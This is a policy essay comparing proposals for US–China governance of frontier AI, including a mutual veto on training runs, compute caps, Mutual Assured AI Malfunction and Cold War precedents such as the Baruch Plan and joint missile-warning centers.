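Untraced chips are a more immediate problem for a veto on training runs than for Plan A. At the speed used earlier for the H100, 500,000 H100s in one place could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six days. A country that had hidden that many could train a model with that much computation without the other country's approval. Plan A can tolerate this as long as the declared projects stay well ahead, but a veto meant to stop every dangerous run fails if even one happens in secret.

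Ordinary computers are a smaller worry. Alexander reports AI 2040's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, too many for any government to use secretly.

### A decade or two

Alexander argues that the two countries should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two, because it may not last longer. Arms control agreements tend to break down. The American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear program barely lasted two years. The hidden chips could also become dangerous after a decade or so. And as chips and algorithms improve, training a dangerous model might eventually take only the hardware of a university laboratory, and inspectors could not hope to find every set of chips that small.

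Some critics would rather use the time to remove the chips. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed dismantling the chip factories and the machines that equip them. The reader estimated that if such a deal failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced models again. One of Plan A's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But in a world that had given up its chips, a secret project with 100,000 of them would matter far more than under Plan A.

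### Caps without keys

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published a draft agreement with a stricter aim. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous AI advances until they could be made safely, while people kept using existing applications. The agreement would limit the number of operations in a training run, and members would track chips and check how their owners used them. It would also restrict research that could make the limits ineffective.

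This is a cap with monitoring, so a company that stayed within the limit would not need the other country's approval for a training run. If China objected to a permitted American run, it would have to persuade the coalition to act. The advantage is that neither government can delay permitted work by not responding. The drawback, as with any fixed cap, is that the negotiators must choose the right limit in advance.

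### What should require a signature

A veto needs a rule for which training runs require consent. The number of operations is the easiest measure, because a company can state it in its request and the chips can count it during the run. But as algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models each year without reaching a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold would extend the rule to smaller runs, which are easier to hide.

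A compute threshold would work better alongside Plan A's limits on algorithms, because most progress would then come from larger training runs. Under Davidson's alternative, algorithms improve while the supply of chips stays fixed, so a veto on only the largest runs could miss most of the important advances.

Plan A limits capability instead, so someone has to judge each new model or method. Kokotajlo says the authors worry most that regulators will approve something dangerous. His example is work that looks like harmless alignment research but is actually training a superintelligent system, which only an expert might recognize.

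A numerical score would leave less to judgment. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each word in a test passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If the passage has *N* words and the model gave the correct ones probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp( −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N* ).

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreement could require approval before a model's perplexity falls below a set value.

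A developer could game this measure by making a model spread its probabilities more evenly across possible words. This would raise the model's perplexity but leave its first choice of word, and so most of its useful ability, unchanged. Perplexity can also miss abilities gained through reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

A veto is also difficult to apply because nobody knows before training a model what its perplexity will be or whether it will exceed Plan A's ceiling on capabilities. Two governments that used either measure would have to approve a run in stages, testing the unfinished model at each stage and refusing to approve the next if it had become too capable. They would also need a test that the developer could not see in advance. They could use a low compute threshold to decide which runs enter this process,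 and the tests to decide which may continue.

### Settling a dispute

The scenario includes a danger that neither a compute threshold nor perplexity would reliably catch. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI system learn new abilities while in use. Safety tests done before release would no longer show what the system could do. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

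*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how each country could cripple the other's computing, but not how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that. Governments usually sign agreements to replace contests of strength with rules, and would hesitate to expose their economies to a rival without such rules. The critique suggests that the plan has this gap because any rule that suited Washington would probably displease Beijing. If the two countries disagreed, a vote would be tied, and neither would want a third country to decide.

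Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. They believe that openness and the threat of destruction would be better than the present situation, even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. The critic answered that leaders would notice other uses for the switch. A country that depended less on AI chips might shut down everyone's chips to gain an advantage. Experts might also never agree that an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can show that missiles are on their way.

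A two-key rule for training runs would fill part of this gap, since no run would start without both governments' signatures. In a dispute, the more cautious government would always win, whether or not it was right. In the 2031 case, the United States could have blocked the Chinese project without a telephone call, if the project needed a run large enough to require approval.

The broader political objection is that governments may still disagree about who should be ahead even if they can see everything in each other's data centers. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to reject. But Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Davidson is sympathetic to the plan but also worries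 that if the deal broke down after China had caught up, China's industrial strength might let it win the race that followed.

Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about where to begin. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States should probably regulate its own companies first and then seek a deal if China raced ahead. He suggested requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He guesses this would slow AI progress by 25–50%, and he expects it to slow China as well, because Chinese companies copy so much American work.

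## Threatened sabotage instead of consent: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The flexHEG proposal and Plan A both need Washington and Beijing to agree. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs only that each government expect the other to sabotage its bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They present MAIM both as a description of the great powers' current situation and as a policy worth maintaining.

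### From a rival's superintelligence to a standoff

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a government that learns its rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it could develop weapons that leave other countries defenseless, for example by locating every nuclear submarine or shooting down every missile. If the rival loses control, the system might kill everyone. They conclude that either outcome threatens the government's survival, so it will act rather than wait.

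They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully automated AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if all these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They expect people to lose control of a recursion that runs at full speed, but fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of this to avoid falling behind. For comparison, the Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of the first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

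The second premise is that a government threatened by such a project can stop it and will warn that it may do so. Frontier training takes place in large data centers that are vulnerable to missiles and hackers. A company could build its data center underground, but construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site before it was finished.

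If both premises hold, a government that bids for dominance should expect to lose its project, so it has no reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff exists by default and that governments only have to recognize it.

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* puts rough numbers on the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American artificial superintelligence (ASI) to leave it almost powerless. He gives a 60% chance that China would then respond with attacks that set American AI back by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, and they are not fully independent, because China is less likely to attack if it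 expects the United States to fight back.

### The ladder of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, followed by covert sabotage that spoils a training run, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centers or their power plants. At the top are broader hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary and want governments to improve their cyberattacks to avoid needing them.

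Each government should know the order of the steps so that it does not mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Companies should build large data centers far from cities to protect civilians. Governments should also distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and the threat of an attack would give them leverage to demand inspections for this purpose. They should keep AI chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, because threats may not deter these groups.

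Hendrycks and colleagues' most unusual advice is to leave data centers vulnerable to sabotage. They want an understanding that nobody will fortify them, similar to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that neither could attack without fear of a nuclear response. They would still protect AI companies from terrorists and disloyal employees, but they consider it unrealistic to keep out a superpower's spies and would not try.

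They also list "joint off-switches" among the measures that could make the standoff more stable. This is the closest they come to a mutual veto. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and expect governments to use the time to make their AI projects more open to one another.

### Recognizing the danger in time

A government that plans to sabotage a rival's AI project has to know when the project has become dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast this with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable and visible in time to react. AI progress comes in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. A country could add chips and lengthen its training runs a little at a time until it was too late for its rival to stop it.

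David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains in *Refining MAIM* (2025) why spies would not solve the problem. Training a model to write better software also makes it better at AI research, whether or not the company intends that. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and they keep finding ways to improve models after training. A foreign government that read all of the developers' internal messages might therefore know little more than the developers do.

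Replying to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) offer the intelligence recursion as a red line, but they also argue that deterrence can work without an exact one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested the limit by taking down the American power grid. An ambiguous limit may be less effective at deterring AI development, though, because a company can hand its research over to AI gradually, while everyone would notice if the grid failed.

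Abecassis also thinks a recursion could move too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, going from recursion to superintelligence would take months to years. By Plan A's estimates, that time would shrink as companies built more data centers.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. A limit there would also delay useful AI, but both are easier to see than a model's abilities. A veto with a compute threshold would have a similar advantage, since a keyholder would be asked about a run before it began instead of having to discover it partway through. Abecassis later helped write the Institute's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

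### Whether a lead would be decisive

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a researcher at the think tank RAND, doubts that there will be a single dangerous moment. He expects AI to advance through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Countries would still need to test new discoveries and build factories for new weapons. If he is right, no country would suddenly be able to dominate the others, and none would have to strike first.

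Wildeford and Delaney add that China was only about six months behind when they wrote in 2025 and could probably steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which AI takes over AI research, could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. They disagree about what happens after that takeover, so the steady gap between American and Chinese models since 2023 does not settle the question.

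Governments might act on the fear even if it were mistaken. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence, but warn that a government unsure of this might still be quick to attack in a crisis. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not currently see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching.

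### How much time sabotage would buy

Sabotage may delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, which he acknowledges are few, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, slowing them but never halting them.

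Mazarr made a related objection in an earlier critique with two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argued that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI sites without using nuclear weapons. They also questioned whether the threat gives a government any reason to stop. It would lose its project whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to escape sabotage.

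Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage can be useful even against a government determined to continue, because it can make the riskiest methods less attractive and force the government to spend money on protection. They add that a government that fortifies its project and refuses to talk reveals its intentions. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but the original claim was that no country would make the bid at all.

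On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, showing how exposed such facilities are. Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026) calls this the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centers during a war. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes that damage to debris from a nearby strike, while *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the site because the US military used it.

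The drones knocked out two of the three groups of data centers in Amazon's Emirati region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking and payment services failed. Some Amazon services were still disrupted ten days later.

The attack supports the claim that a data center is an easy target, but it is weak evidence that threatening one would restrain a rival's AI program. Iran was already at war with the United States and was not trying to stop anyone from training a model. The buildings it hit were in countries without nuclear weapons and served ordinary customers. The outages also show a risk of MAIM, because an attack on a data center that hosts both research and public services would hurt people who had nothing to do with the research.

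### Whether the threat could start a war

China might hesitate to sabotage an American project because the United States could retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, and they compare the risks a government might then take with those the United States took in the Cuban missile crisis. Early on, sabotage would have the best chance of working, but few people would see a reason for it, so the threat would be hard to believe. By the time the reason was obvious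 and the threat most believable, the project might be nearly finished, and its owner would have the most to lose by giving it up.

Better security could make the standoff more dangerous. If companies learned to keep out spies and hackers, a rival would lose its less escalatory options for sabotage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) prefer deterrence to an unrestrained race, but warn that a standoff that relied only on missiles would be dangerously unstable.

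Attacks at the bottom of the escalation ladder are also hard to use as warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out an attack, since the project suffers either way. But they also want early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An attack gives no warning if it looks like an ordinary software fault, and it invites retaliation if everyone can trace it.

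Mazarr and his colleagues feared that each government would watch the other with near paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A country close to superintelligence would also have reason to hurry, hoping to finish before its rival attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects and prepare to disrupt them in any case, so governments should at least agree on what would provoke an attack.

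Mazarr proposes the opposite policy, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programs and would disperse and protect their data centers so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient. These measures would reduce the temptation to strike first, but they would leave no way to stop a project that really was dangerous. A mutual veto could fill that gap, because training would still require the rival's approval even in a data center that could withstand a drone attack.

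### Refusing a signature and attacking a data center

Aarne and Petrie liken a mutual veto to MAIM, calling it a less explosive variant, because both give the trailing country some leverage over the leader. They differ mainly in what it takes to use that leverage and what happens afterwards.

| | Agreed veto | Threatened sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Both countries accept locked chips in advance | Neither country agrees to anything |
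| Information needed | What the proposed run is for, and whether the rival has unlocked chips | Which project is dangerous, how far it has progressed and how to disrupt it |
| Cost of a false alarm | A delayed training run | Damage, possible deaths and retaliation |
| Reversibility | The keyholder can sign later | The owner must repair or rebuild, and may want revenge |
| Risk of war | Low while both countries keep the agreement | Higher with each step up the ladder |
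| If one side cheats | It trains without permission, and its rival must find out and respond | It hides or fortifies its project, and its rival must give up or escalate |

The more harm a false alarm would do, the more certain a government has to be before it acts. Suppose a disaster would do 100 units of harm, an attack to prevent it would do 30, and refusing a signature would do 1. If either action would prevent the disaster, an attack is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is above 30%, but a refusal is worthwhile at anything above 1%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a keyholder could act on early and uncertain evidence. Because refusing does so little harm by comparison, a keyholder might also refuse too often, or use refusals to win concessions on other matters.

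If Beijing cannot decide what to do about an American project, the project continues under MAIM but has to wait under a veto. A veto is therefore more reliable against a danger that develops gradually, because nobody has to choose when to start a conflict. However, the American company bears the burden of delays caused by Chinese indecision.

A veto over training alone would not cover the start of an intelligence recursion, which could run on existing models. A rival could sabotage that research directly, but a keyholder could stop the research only if the agreement also covered large deployments or all use of the chips.

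The two arrangements also need opposite kinds of security. Delaney's list of policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM includes forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into AI projects and disrupt them without missiles. A veto, by contrast, needs chips that even a government cannot tamper with. Those protections could also make the data centers that house the chips harder to sabotage, and sabotage is one of the few responses left to the other country if its rival breaks the locks on its own chips.

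### Whether deterrence would lead to a veto

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a path to cooperation. Governments now have little reason to let foreign inspectors into their data centers. They would have more reason if secrecy made an attack more likely, and inspections could then support enforceable limits on AI. A veto might follow, because it would let the leading country face a possible refusal instead of a possible attack.

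Abecassis considers this reasoning circular. China can't credibly threaten a dangerous project it can't identify, and it may not be able to identify one without the inspections the threat is supposed to obtain. It could threaten ordinary data centers or other property until the United States let inspectors in, but governments have reason to resist blackmail. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might instead promise massive retaliation, fortify its data centers and hide its progress. That would leave both countries with less information and less trust.

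The opposite claim is that deterrence makes a veto unnecessary. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM can stabilize relations without long treaty negotiations, and they reject a voluntary halt to AI development because governments would break it without a threat of force. If sabotage worked reliably, a country could stop its rival without persuading it to accept locked chips. Reliable sabotage is unlikely, given the critics' doubts about visibility and delay. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement.

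A mutual veto becomes attractive to both countries when the leader fears sabotage and the rival fears the consequences of attempting it. The leader would have no reason to grant a veto if sabotage was almost certain to fail, and the rival would not need one if sabotage was almost certain to succeed at little risk. Delaney's estimate of a one-in-four chance that MAIM would slow AI by six months or more suggests that a veto could appeal to both countries if their governments shared his view.

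Fear of AI itself might lead the US and China to agree without threats. In a simple model, Aarne and Petrie suppose that each country values winning the race 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and that the first to break an agreement would have a 75% chance of winning. Believing that there is about a 10% risk of catastrophe could then be enough to make both countries keep the agreement. The result depends on both governments believing in that risk, and on neither thinking that cheating would make it much easier to win.

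Even in the best case, a veto could not soon replace the threat of sabotage, because the chips a veto needs are years away and both countries can already attempt sabotage. Delaney argues that any standoff would last only if each country could confirm the other was complying, since otherwise both would feel pressure to break out first.

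## Cold War offers to share or jointly staff strategic systems

Under a mutual veto, two rivals would share control of a strategic technology. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed sharing strategic technology of their own more than once, and after the Cold War, American and Russian officers briefly watched for missile launches from the same room.

These episodes differ in what one side offered to share. Sharing technology means giving a rival a design or a working system. Sharing information means telling the rival what one's own systems are doing or detecting. Sharing the power to stop means agreeing not to use a system without the rival's consent. A mutual veto requires sharing the power to stop and enough information to use that power sensibly, but neither country has to give away a model.

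### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put atomic energy under international control. Most of the plan came from a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and its advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the committee and its advisers proposed an international authority that would own or manage whatever a country needed to make a bomb, rather than relying mainly on inspections.

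President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the twelve-member UN Atomic Energy Commission. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech. Under the plan, an international authority would keep track of the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that produced dangerous amounts of bomb material, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work, such as operating research reactors, under license.

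Baruch expected this monopoly to make inspection easier. Any dangerous plant outside the authority's control would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge whether it was peaceful. He also wanted the authority to lead the world in atomic research, so that its staff would recognize misuse.

The authority would spread its plants around the world, and a country might seize the ones on its territory. Baruch estimated that the country could then build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted punishment to be swift. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto punishment, but Baruch insisted that no country should be able to use its veto to protect itself after breaking the atomic agreement. Acheson's committee had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that it distrusted the Soviet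 Union.

The United States would keep its bombs until the control system worked and penalties were in place. It would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority everything it knew about producing atomic energy.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. He wanted a convention that banned the use, production and storage of atomic weapons and required countries to destroy their stocks, which only the United States had, within three months of the convention taking effect. Governments would have six months to pass laws punishing violators, and after the ban was in force they would discuss how to check compliance. Gromyko defended this order for years. In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), he argued that international control had no purpose until countries had agreed to prohibit the weapons.

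Soviet documents discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Moscow moved somewhat on inspection, although the Department of Energy's history describes a debate in which neither side moved. In October 1946, the scientific adviser Dmitrii Skobeltsyn warned that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether. The next month, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. By the end of December, Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make their routine decisions by majority vote, Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* for the New York Herald Tribune.

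Gromyko would not give up the veto over punishment. On December 30, the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

Soviet officials publicly objected that the plan would put their atomic industry under American control. Gromyko called the proposed authority a kind of international trust that American companies would run as they pleased. According to an official Soviet history on the Marxists Internet Archive, the plan would also have let the United States collect military intelligence. These fears had some basis, because most UN members were closer to Washington than to Moscow and the authority would have had access to Soviet mines and plants while the United States still had its bombs.

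But Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and he probably would not have accepted a fairer version either. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American ones. The United States considered no major concessions because it was bringing its soldiers home from Europe and saw the bomb as protection against the Soviet army.

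Baruch opposed a Security Council veto over punishment because a country accused of building a bomb could use it to gain time and carry on. A mutual veto over AI would have the opposite effect, since a training run could not go ahead until both countries signed. It would therefore serve Baruch's purpose of preventing a violator from gaining time by objecting.

The license requirement was the part of his plan closest to a mutual veto. A country would have needed the authority's permission for even its safer atomic work, but no rival could have blocked that permission alone. If the Soviet Union had held such a veto, it could not have been outvoted, but it would still have objected to opening its plants before the Americans destroyed their bombs. China could make a similar complaint about a veto that covered only new chips.

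### Reagan's offer to share missile defense

Forty years later, President Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defense technology that did not yet exist. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research program to find ways of shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could attack first and then use its defenses to stop the few Soviet missiles that survived. According to the Nuclear Museum, Reagan had already offered to share SDI before he met Mikhail Gorbachev in Iceland, and Gorbachev did not find the offer credible.

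Reagan repeated the offer in Reykjavik on October 11, 1986, according to the American minutes in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He proposed that the two countries immediately sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defense as both eliminated their ballistic missiles. The defenses would then protect both countries against cheating and attacks by other countries. He reminded Gorbachev that the United States had offered to hand over its atomic weapons in 1946, when it could have dictated to the world.

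Near the end of the meeting, Reagan suggested that both countries develop defenses and that the Soviet Union share its defenses if they turned out better than the American ones. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the idea of sharing seriously, because the United States would not give the Soviet Union oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories. He said that sharing its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution" and would not happen. Reagan answered that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not benefit from it. Gorbachev said he did not think the president knew what the project contained.

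Reagan may well have been sincere in offering to share the benefits of missile defense, but Gorbachev still had reasons to doubt the offer. The technology was years away, so a later president would have had to deliver it. "Benefits" could mean the designs or only some protection from an American system. The United States was also already refusing to sell the Soviet Union other technology, which gave Moscow a way to judge the promise. Beijing could judge an American promise to share frontier AI the same way, since Washington restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.

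Gorbachev instead proposed that both countries promise not to leave the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for ten years, during which they would make deep cuts in their nuclear weapons. They would also confine work on space-based defenses to laboratories, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. In his final offer the next day, Reagan accepted the ten years but wanted to continue the research, development and testing that the treaty allowed, according to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1986). Gorbachev insisted on the laboratory restriction, and the summit ended without an agreement.

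Gorbachev's proposal was closer to a veto than Reagan's. If accepted, it would have barred the United States from testing space weapons outside a laboratory for ten years unless the Soviet Union agreed to change the terms. The Soviet Union's power would have been only legal, because nothing in the hardware would have stopped an American test. Under Reagan's offer, the Soviet Union might have received the finished technology but would have had no say in whether the United States developed or used it.

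### Watching for missiles together

In 1995, Russia's military briefly mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for an American nuclear missile, and many of Russia's launch-detection satellites were failing. In September 1998, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share early-warning information and create a permanent joint center in Russia.

The United States and Russia could not build a permanent joint early warning center before the end of 1999, when officials feared that computers would confuse the year 2000 with 1900. American officials did not expect this error to launch a missile, but a faulty warning system might report an attack that was not happening. *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center* (Garamone, 1999), published by the Pentagon's news service, reported that Russia agreed in February 1999 to a temporary center in Colorado Springs.

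The next month, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over its treatment of Kosovo, and Russia objected strongly. On March 26, a Russian defense official announced that the ministry would stop cooperating with the Pentagon on the computer problem, according to the Arms Control Association. The break may not have been complete, since a Pentagon official quoted by the Acronym Institute (1999) told reporters in Moscow in April that Russia had not formally suspended anything. The two defense ministers revived the plan in September, after the bombing ended.

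The center operated from December 21, 1999 to January 16, 2000. Eighteen Russian officers worked near the main American surveillance center but not inside it, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American translators. Their data came from NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. If the data showed a launch anywhere, the officers would discuss it and report to Moscow by secure telephone.

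Under this arrangement, the two countries shared information, but neither had any control over the other's missiles. A Russian officer who thought an American commander was overreacting could only telephone Moscow.

The Kosovo dispute shows how easily an unrelated quarrel can interrupt technical cooperation, even when an accident would hurt both countries. The United States and Russia lost several months of preparation in 1999, though they still opened the center on time. Russia later suspended New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, during another war. If a US–China AI veto depended on similar cooperation, an interruption of several months could delay every new frontier training run in both countries.

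### The Moscow center that never opened

Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the agreement for the permanent center in June 2000. Its text (American Presidency Project, *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center*, 2000) gives the center's American and Russian heads equal rights in managing it. Officers from both countries would work shifts together, and the two governments would split the costs.

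For each ballistic missile launch, the countries would report the time, the general class of missile, where it came from, its direction, and where and when they expected it to land. They would report their own launches and any by other countries that could threaten them or cause confusion. Neither would have to reveal which satellite or radar had detected the launch. The reports would arrive almost immediately "if possible", and the officers would help resolve ambiguous cases.

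An AI agreement could use the same method. A data center's operator could report the size and timing of a training run in an agreed format without revealing the algorithm, and a joint staff could investigate anything odd. Under the missile agreement, though, each country could compare the other's reports with data from its own sensors. A government cannot observe a foreign training run from space in nearly as much detail, so it would need inspectors or trusted chips to check the reports.

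The agreement also barred construction from starting until the two countries had settled who would pay for any damage. They hoped to open the center in June 2001 and have it fully running that September, according to International Information Programs, a US government information service. But Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction. American officials feared setting a precedent for projects elsewhere, according to a Fox News report from about 2001. The project also lost momentum as Clinton left office and George W. Bush reviewed American policy toward Russia.

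The U.S.-Russian missile warning center never opened. In an update reported in Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*, Admiral James Ellis, a senior American commander, cited cost-sharing and liability among the issues still unresolved.

Taxes and liability seem minor compared with the danger of an accidental nuclear war, so they may have mattered mainly because neither government wanted the center enough to compromise. Liability could be a much harder problem for an AI veto. If Beijing delayed a company's training run by mistake, thousands of expensive chips might sit idle, and an agreement would have to settle whether anyone owed the company compensation.

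Some experts doubted that the center would have helped. Geoffrey Forden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that Russian officers would not trust American information in a crisis, when they would need it most. He wanted the United States to help Russia repair its own warning system. Hank Cooper of High Frontier, a group that promoted missile defense, wanted to offer this help only if Russia accepted the American defenses it opposed. This resembles hold-up, although Russia did not yet depend on the help.

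Forden's objection applies to an AI agreement that relies on each country's own reports. It applies less to a two-key lock, because a keyholder that distrusted a report could refuse to sign. That would delay the training run, whereas distrust in a missile crisis could contribute to a war.

### Why neither side offered a veto

No American or Soviet leader in these episodes offered the other side a veto over his own country's weapons. Nuclear deterrence makes such an offer almost impossible, because a country could not strike back if its attacker had to approve the launch. Even permissive action links divide control of a weapon only among people who serve the same government.

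Waiting a week for a signature before starting an AI training run would not leave a country defenseless, because a training run is not a response to an attack. In that respect, a government could accept a veto over training more easily than a veto over missiles. The training veto would be harder to accept commercially, because a missile can deter an attack without being launched, while a company earns nothing from a model it isn't allowed to train.

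The Baruch Plan, Reykjavik and the warning centers are therefore not precedents for the central idea of a mutual veto proposal. The Colorado center is a precedent for something smaller, a joint staff with a narrow task and a fixed end date. It ran for less than four weeks, and the officers relied on data that the United States had chosen to provide.

### A joint American and Chinese AI laboratory

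The idea of ending a race by sharing what both sides are racing to build has returned with AI. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (April 2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib proposed that the two countries merge two of their best AI companies and make the result the world's leading laboratory. Their example is a merger of OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which they call OpenSeek.

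They think sharing suits AI better than disarmament does. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals, but a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth. The leading country can also share a model at almost no cost and keep its own copy, because a model is a file. If both countries had the same model, neither could use it to dominate the other.

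Goldstein and Salib recognize the problem that Gorbachev raised. If each country only promised to share its best model, either could secretly build a better one and hand over an inferior version. They therefore propose a joint laboratory, where Chinese researchers would help build the model and would know how it worked. Both governments would direct their AI investments to the laboratory and give it the largest supply of computing power in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions.

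The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country with too few chips to run it. This may be the hardest part for Washington to accept. If the split covered all computing power, not just the laboratory's, American companies, which own most of it, would have to give up a large share or wait for China to catch up.

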